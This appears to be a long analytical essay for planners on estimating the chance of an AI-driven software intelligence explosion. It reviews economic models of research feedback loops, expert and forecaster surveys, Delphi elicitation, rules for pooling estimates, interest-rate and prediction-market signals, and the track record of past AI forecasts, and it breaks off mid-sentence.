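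In Tadepalli's model, research is never fully automated, and the capability condition depends on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. This makes it possible to use current data, because people still do much of the research.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen. Their weighted average is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold per year. On a logarithmic scale, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

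Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of which AI research tasks AI systems can do. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate (here 50%), measured by how long they take a skilled human. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates how work is distributed between short and long tasks, then calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

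Software progress accounts for 46% of the growth in the horizon, and more computing power for the rest. With that adjustment, the estimated capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

This higher figure is uncertain because the calculation of how much work lies in long tasks uses 96 tasks, only 15 of which take a person more than four hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the same curve to every task longer than one hour, the capability returns would have been about 1.4. Ord also warns that a time horizon can rise without limit as a model approaches perfect reliability on a narrow set of tasks, while other abilities that research needs lag behind.

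To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

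The four efficiency estimates that make up the average vary widely, from a gain of about 1.1-fold per year to 3.2-fold. Used alone, the lowest estimate would give an efficiency return of 0.1 and the highest would give 1.4. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model, leaving only about 2.6-fold over the whole period from the other changes.

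Tadepalli gives this estimate a weight of one sixth, but leaving it out would also be defensible. Without it, and with the relative weights of the other three unchanged, the efficiency returns would rise from 1.07 to 1.26, and the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition would rise from 56% to roughly 70%.

The 49% is the share of draws in which the model's long-run conditions hold. Tadepalli states that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The conditions also don't specify when an explosion would happen, and it could be late. For example, putting r = 1.07 into the basic equation, with β = 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, gives a tenfold speed-up only after about seven years. A firm with a three-year plan would be making a serious mistake if it entered 49% as the chance of an explosion within that period.

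The model also leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, and includes only what the automated researchers run on. If experiments are a bottleneck, the 49% is too high. Other omissions lower the estimate. Tadepalli does not model full automation, and if an AI system became much better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count it only as more efficient at that task.

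### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

Automated researchers would have to share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this constraint is by estimating the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and computing power. This elasticity describes how easily a company can use more of one to make up for less of the other.

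If the elasticity is above 1, better thinking can compensate for scarce chips, for example through more careful choice of experiments, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps useful research effort, so an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

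"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during this period, so the paper could examine how far the companies shifted towards it. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power was 2.58, which implies that labour can replace computing power quite easily.

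They then repeated the analysis, assuming that research progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so much that each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

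The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need from their chips. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending between research and training in 2024, and applied the same ratio of one to three to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

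Epoch AI later estimated a very different division of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, with only 10% going to final training runs and 90% to experiments. A constant error of this kind would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would.

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can learn from small experiments and extrapolate. Under Whitfill and Wu's equations, this escapes the ceiling only if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating. A company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many, but that is a one-off gain and the ceiling remains. AI researchers might keep improving, since extrapolation is itself a research problem they could work on, but there is little evidence either way.

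AI companies could settle much of this dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they randomly vary how much labour and computing power their research teams get. An easier option it suggests is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Until someone does this, a planner should treat the 49% estimate as applying only if experiments are not a bottleneck. If they are, the chance of an explosion from software alone is close to zero, though an explosion that also involved new chips would still be possible.

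### Partial automation and the strength of the loop

Whitfill and Wu's equations begin with an AI system that can fully replace human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop could already sustain itself while AI systems do only part of the work. They split the loop into three links and estimate how strongly each responds to the one before it:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
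- how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable
- how much more capable AI systems become when algorithms improve

The strength of the loop is the product of the three responses, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. One very weak response can therefore keep the product below 1 even if the other two are strong.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first response at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and put the third response at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if the second response exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

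Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive in early 2026, and the company's models gained 16 points over the period in question, which compounds to 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to increase as models improve.

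Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, is more sceptical. In a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI systems to eventually improve themselves without human help, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a smaller gap, since 15% is about 1.7 times 9%. The size of the gap depends heavily on how much AI systems raise researchers' productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would work out to 4.4% per point, which would make the loop about 3.4 times too weak. A gain of 1.4 times would work out to 2.1% per point and make the loop about 7 times too weak, which is within Naam's range. If the lower self-reports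 are more accurate, then, Naam's figure is not extreme.

Under other reasonable assumptions, Anthropic's reported gain would already exceed the threshold. One recent estimate, which includes every stage of building a model, is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still grew threefold, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%. But research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

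Naam's other main evidence is that AI systems can do little research without help. In OpenAI's internal data for the first seven months of 2026, the company's models had a time horizon of about 15 minutes on research tasks at an 80% success rate. METR had estimated about three hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on coding tasks, and benchmark scores suggested about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Real research therefore seems much harder for AI systems than the benchmarks imply, though Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

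In Tadepalli's model, the strength of the loop depends on the growth of the horizon rather than its level, so a short horizon does not by itself make the loop weak. The difference between 15 minutes and four hours is four doublings, or about 17 months at the recent rate, which would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for all seven months, which may count against an explosion. One explanation is that the horizon on real research tasks was hardly growing, in which case Tadepalli's capability estimate is too high. Another is that researchers gave the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide real progress. OpenAI reported that its staff were delegating more complex work, which fits the second explanation.

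Partial automation can also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. AI systems are best at problems where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making a piece of code run faster. If that code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, further improvements can at most double it. Overall progress then depends on the parts of AI research that AI systems cannot yet improve.

For an organisation outside the AI industry, Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities may matter more. AI systems could quickly become better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while improving much more slowly at work that is harder to check. A software company would then be affected long before a hospital.

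Revenue can also speed up AI progress. More capable systems earn more, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next systems more capable. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation, partly because they expect it to be slower. A planner looking ten years ahead should give it more weight than one looking two years ahead.

### What a planner can take from a model

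The models are more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for producing a probability. Four quantities stand out.

| Quantity | Source | Values | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in efficiency | Tadepalli | 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold | Gives efficiency returns of 0.1 to 1.4, and an explosion needs more than 1 |
| Substitution between research labour and computing power | Whitfill and Wu | −0.10 or 2.58 | Below 1, a fixed stock of chips almost certainly prevents an explosion |
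| Gain in research productivity per capability point | Cunningham and colleagues | 2% to 9% | The loop sustains itself above 15%, or above 7% if algorithms improve tenfold a year |
| Shortest possible generation time | Ord | Unknown | Limits how fast progress can become |

Planners can use Tadepalli's 49% if they state its conditions. An accurate entry in a plan would say that a software intelligence explosion occurs, at no stated date, in 49% of simulations that assume experiments are not a bottleneck. In the chain from automation to self-sustaining progress to effects on the organisation, this figure informs only the second step. Planners still need to add a date and correct for the chance that the model is wrong. Li and colleagues give dates in a randomised version of the basic equation, but present them as illustrations, not forecasts.

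The figure should also differ between organisations, because some have better data. A large AI developer knows how quickly its own systems are becoming cheaper to run at a given level of performance. If its rate is in the slowest fifth of Tadepalli's range, the developer could replace 49% with almost zero. If the rate is in the fastest fifth, it could use 85%. An insurer or a pension fund cannot do this unless developers publish the data, so it could be relying on 49% when the developer has good reason to use a very different number.

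## Estimating the probability from experts, forecasters and markets

The models don't provide a date, so an organisation has to rely on human judgement for one, and also to correct the models' errors. It can collect that judgement directly or try to infer it from market prices. Many people have made forecasts about advanced AI, but very few have addressed the question a planner needs to answer. METR's survey on a threefold acceleration comes closest, but only 18 people took part. METR warns that some of its aggregate figures are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

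### What the surveys asked

The largest survey to ask about an intelligence explosion dates from October 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. The research group AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording. About 300 respondents rated how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "about even chance", though 47% of respondents chose a lower band and 29% a higher one.

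A planner cannot enter that answer as 50%, because the argument covers only what *could* happen once AI already does nearly all the research. Another 298 respondents assumed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave a median 20% chance of a roughly tenfold speed-up within two years of that point. The survey's forecast was a 10% chance of such machines by 2027. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 2% chance of an explosion by 2029 along that route. This estimate is crude because it combines answers from different respondents, but it shows that one survey can support either "about even" or 2%, depending on what the reader assumes has already happened.

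The format of a question also affects the answers. Half the respondents named the year in which the chance of such machines would reach 50%, and they put it 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied a 50% chance in 34 years. An organisation that runs its own survey should ask both ways.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, is newer and repeats its surveys, so its results show how fast opinion changes. According to *Introducing LEAP*, more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer monthly questions over three years. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

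LEAP's late-2025 survey focused on AI research and the idea that it might accelerate itself. The headline questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concern benchmark scores, junior hiring, data centres and company valuations. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. That would be a striking sign of automation, but it could happen without any speed-up in AI research.

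LEAP's best-known figure for rapid progress by 2030 is a predicted share of votes. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for actual probabilities of three similar scenarios. In the rapid one, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days. Economists gave it 14.0% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The chance of an intelligence explosion could be higher than these figures, because an explosion does not require the scenario's robots that can help in any home or factory, or lower, because AI could reach the scenario's level by steady progress.

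These panels may be more useful for the last step of the chain, the effects on a particular organisation. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey on risks, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. An insurer that accepts those figures should prepare for losses to at least double, and to more than triple if progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a median forecast of a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Anyone adjusting a forecast that assumes no slowdown could start from that figure, though one restricted release would be much less than a slowdown.

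People who work on AI safety expect faster progress. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in the field of existential risk, estimated when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and 22% answered 2030 or earlier. That median is 17 years earlier than LEAP's conditional median of 2050 for AGI, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work.

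These numbers don't show why people disagree, and interviews are better for that. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, each time faster and better than the last, with exponential growth in capabilities and eventually no need for people. (Strictly, exponential growth is the r = 1 case, in which progress does not accelerate.) Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

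The interviews produced no probabilities, so they don't show that experts think an explosion is likely. Nor does the finding that 20 of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, because a risk can be severe and urgent even if its probability is only 5%.

### Who answered, and what they stand to gain

Most people these researchers approached did not take part. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 14% of them. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15%. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average.

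Researchers can partly correct for differences in who responds. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to senior and North American economists, who were under-represented, and the results barely changed. Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, although authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as others. Neither check can detect people who declined because they don't take the subject seriously or because they are too busy automating research.

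The summit attendees' early dates partly reflect how people come to be invited, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career on preventing an AI catastrophe. Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 participants through recommendations and through contacts from an AI safety training programme, which also paid for the study.

The evidence is mixed on whether a person's employer predicts their forecast. In Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. LEAP found no such pattern among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of its 408 comparisons between groups, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Both results can be right, because only 20 of LEAP's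 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so a difference confined to those companies would hardly show. The interview sample was also small, with seven current company researchers and nine academics.

The interviews show how a researcher's workplace could raise or lower their forecast. Company researchers described colleagues who discuss recursive self-improvement openly and managers who encourage it. An academic said that raising the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher said that academics fear for their funding. Sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

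People who publish or promote estimates may benefit from a particular answer. A developer gains from a high estimate when it raises money and from a low one when a legislator proposes to regulate it. A fund that owns shares in chipmakers gains if others expect a boom, and a short seller gains if they expect a bust. Campaigners attract attention and donations when the estimated probability of something dangerous is high. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) discloses that the project had the support and partnership of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. Thomas Dietterich,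 a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that merely asking researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction promotes the idea that it might.

None of this shows that a particular number is wrong. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for Karger and colleagues' survey, yet the survey produced some of the lowest figures for rapid progress. An incentive indicates which way someone might shade an estimate, but not how far. It is more informative to ask whether the person has made decisions that would be costly if the estimate were wrong, such as signing a ten-year lease or turning down a pension.

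### Running an elicitation

An organisation that asks for an estimate in a meeting will probably get the opinion of whoever speaks first or ranks highest. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. Participants answer privately, a facilitator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and everyone answers again.

The evidence for Delphi is favourable but comes from easier problems than forecasting an intelligence explosion. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so while they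 show that Delphi reduces the usual faults of committees, they don't show that it works for an event without precedent.

The following version should suit the insurer's question about a six-month burst of AI progress, or any question with a similarly exact wording.

1. Choose six to ten people who are likely to disagree. They should include someone who has worked at a leading AI developer, a sceptical academic, a forecaster with a good record and someone who knows the organisation's own exposure. Ask each of them to suggest a person who would disagree with them, as Field and colleagues did. Everyone declares their employer and relevant investments.
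2. Send out the question with the same background data for everyone, and ask each person to describe a world in which the answer is yes.
3. Collect private written estimates for each step of the chain and for the whole, with reasons and the two or three sources that mattered most. Return any that contradict themselves. Karger and colleagues did this when, for example, someone's probabilities did not add up to 100%.
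4. Circulate the estimates and reasons without names, then hold a discussion about the step where people differ most. Senior staff speak last.
5. Collect private estimates again, and keep both rounds.
6. Combine the second round by a rule chosen before the first, and report the individual estimates next to the result.

Ten outsiders working eight hours each would cost $8,000 at the $100 an hour that Karger and colleagues paid. Inside knowledge is harder to get. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI systems that can do AI research for their own use. If that happens, most outside experts would be judging from older systems.

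People may still disagree after discussion, and the organisation should not press them to agree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments and mostly kept their original views. One participant blamed this partly on fatigue, because the exchange began after months of other work. Estimates that still differ after a short, early discussion are informative, provided people can say what evidence would change their minds, as METR's participants could. If AI systems beat people at open-ended, month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median estimate would rise from 8% to 18%, almost level with the experts'.

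An organisation's time is probably best spent on estimating the effects of highly capable AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how such AI would affect it, and less because they expected it at different times. In the scenario where AI progresses rapidly, economists forecast yearly economic growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while AI specialists forecast 5.3%.

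### Combining the estimates

Suppose three members of the panel still give 2%, 10% and 60% after the second round. The arithmetic mean is 24%, and the median is 10%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the *odds*, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds here are 0.020, 0.111 and 1.5. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.150, which converts back to a probability of 0.150 / 1.150, or 13%.

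The methods differ in which forecaster has the most influence.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 60% | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| 0.2%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 6% |
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 21% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if the forecasters hold rival theories and the organisation thinks each theory is equally likely to be true. For example, one forecaster might think a shortage of chips for experiments rules out an explosion, while another thinks it barely matters. There is then a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 60%, so fair betting odds must give that figure a third of the weight. However, one overconfident forecaster can raise the mean considerably.

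The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default when forecasters of similar skill are reading the same evidence and differ mostly because of noise. It is sensitive to the difference between 0.2% and 2%, which barely affects the arithmetic mean. However, a single carelessly stated tiny probability can greatly lower the result, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

The median works well for a large panel in which some people may have misread the question or deliberately exaggerated, but in a panel of three it is just the middle person's estimate.

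Disagreement about an intelligence explosion seems to come more from rival theories than from noise, which favours combining the estimates with an arithmetic mean. A fair objection is that nobody knows whether the theories deserve equal weight. Either way, an organisation has to choose its rule before seeing the results, because someone who already knows that the rules give 10%, 13% and 24% can pick the one that supports the plan they prefer.

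The panel should also average members' final answers, not their estimates for each step. The three colleagues' earlier chains multiplied out to 10%, 1.8% and 33.6%, which average 15.1%. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying gives 10.7%. This is too low as an average of their views, because a person who gives a high probability for one step tends to give high probabilities for the others.

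How much weight agreement deserves depends on whether people relied on independent evidence, and no formula can determine that from their probabilities alone. Suppose three people start at 10%, and each then reads something that doubles the odds, from 1:9 to 2:9. All three report 18%. If they read three independent pieces of evidence, someone who had seen all three would double the odds three times, to 8:9, and say 47%. If they all read the same forecast, the right answer is still 18%, even with a hundred people. Many people who think about intelligence explosions read the same few models, newsletters and scenarios, so the panel has to list its sources. Three people who all cite Tadepalli's 49% should count as roughly one opinion about whether the feedback loop sustains itself.

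### What markets can say

Market prices seem to avoid these problems, because traders lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, contain a forecast of advanced AI. If people expect to be much richer in future, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarce and real interest rates rise. In the simplest version of the theory:

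real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × expected growth in consumption

Here θ (theta) measures how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. With θ at 1, impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 10%, the rate would be 11%.

Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within those decades or markets are badly underestimating it. Investors could profit if markets are wrong, but a planner cannot tell from the rates alone which explanation is true. In *Mercatus Center's Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

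The signal is weak even if the theory is right. With the numbers above, a 10% chance of 10% growth raises the rate from 3% to only about 3.8%, and a change in government borrowing could easily raise it as much. An explosion that stayed mostly inside AI research, with little effect on what people consume, would not show up in the rate.

Economists also disagree about whether rates would rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI mainly brought new products, such as treatments for ageing, people might save more now to afford them later, which would push rates down. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled a world in which a household's wealth determines how much automated labour it will control, and found that expecting such AI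 raises interest rates substantially before it arrives. But in the version of Maresca's later model reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

This makes the best direct evidence hard to interpret. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied bond yields around the release of major AI models and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Under the simple theory, the fall means investors had become less convinced of fast growth, or of extreme outcomes such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Under Maresca's later model, yields would fall slightly if investors had become more convinced. Until economists settle the direction of the effect, a planner should not derive a probability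 from interest rates.

Traders in a prediction market can bet directly on an intelligence explosion by buying shares that pay $1 if it happens. For an election, the share price is a fair guide to the probability because a dollar is worth about the same whoever wins. But an intelligence explosion could make money much less useful, through abundance or catastrophe, or could leave the exchange unable to pay. A trader who believes the chance is 20% but expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them if it happens should pay at most about 11 cents for a share. A trader who also believes the chance is 20%, but expects to lose their job in an explosion and so values a dollar twice as much in that case, should pay up to about 33 cents.

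The delay before a market pays out also distorts its prices. Suppose a market closes in three years and pays no interest on stakes, while a savings account pays 4% a year. Even someone certain that the event won't happen should pay at most 89 cents for a "no" share that would return a dollar. A few enthusiasts can therefore hold the "yes" price at 11 cents even if everyone else thinks the event is impossible. An 11-cent price could come from traders who put the chance near zero, or from traders who put it at 20% but doubt that the winnings will be worth much.

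## Checking the accuracy of past forecasts

Most people who have estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion have also forecast events whose outcomes are now known. An organisation can use that record when deciding whose estimate to trust. For AI, the record is short and consists mainly of forecasts of benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test problems). Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The record is much less useful for choosing between a 10% and a 30% probability of an intelligence explosion.

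### Forecasts that have come due

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity put 172 questions to 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 that have resolved. Four of these concerned AI systems' results on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

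| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because fast improvement in language models contributed to all of them, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent would give a joint probability of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts.

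The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So general scepticism about new technology doesn't explain their error on AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules had an advantage, since many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

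LEAP, the institute's later panel, made a similar error on a test of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the experts' median forecast was a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, so the 2030 forecast came true about five years early. But the test was small. A reader of the institute's post noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five of fifteen problems, and that earlier models had solved three of the fifteen between them, though none had solved more than one. Part of the jump therefore came from one model solving problems that different models could already solve.

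In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Almost all of the growth that the panel expected by December had therefore happened before the survey closed.

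A simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than the panel's medians. METR's 50% time horizon had been doubling every 131 days. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 5.8 hours by the end of December. The panel's medians imply a doubling time of about 210 days, a marked slowdown.

Some forecasters have done well. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited from an AI newsletter and social media, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks (40% against an actual 40.7% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems), too low on two others and too high on one. They were less accurate about revenue, forecasting an annualised $16 billion for three leading AI companies, just over half the actual $30.4 billion. Enthusiasm about AI may have helped these forecasters,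 half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They also had to look only a year ahead, and the survey results can't separate these two explanations.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd sits on the LEAP panel, had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and chose which forecasts to compare, so the ranking deserves some caution. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet, which may be the more relevant result for an organisation outside the AI industry.

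### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in unusual detail, so outsiders can follow how its members changed their minds. The group forecasts several milestones, and anyone who compares an older forecast for one with a newer forecast for another may mistake the difference for a revision.

In *AI 2027*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That November, they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because the range of plausible dates extends much further after 2027 than before it. The scenario's forecasting model gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", while co-author Eli Lifland expected 2030.

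*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, examined the model's code and found the method much weaker than its presentation suggested. A graph the group had shared also contained an error. By early 2026 the time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model at the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph. Someone checking the forecast could therefore have called it accurate or about 50% too fast, depending on whether they used the model run or the graph.

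Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the rest of the scenario in February. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. The best score on a benchmark of software repairs was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The February figure would also have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of by category.

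An average can also obscure the quantity that matters most. A critic at the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, the speed-up of AI research by AI, on which the scenario's intelligence explosion depends, had reached only 17% of its predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, a sign of practical usefulness, had since exceeded the prediction.

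Meanwhile the group had replaced its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because partial automation speeds up research less in the new model. From then on the main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The median forecasts for this milestone changed as follows:

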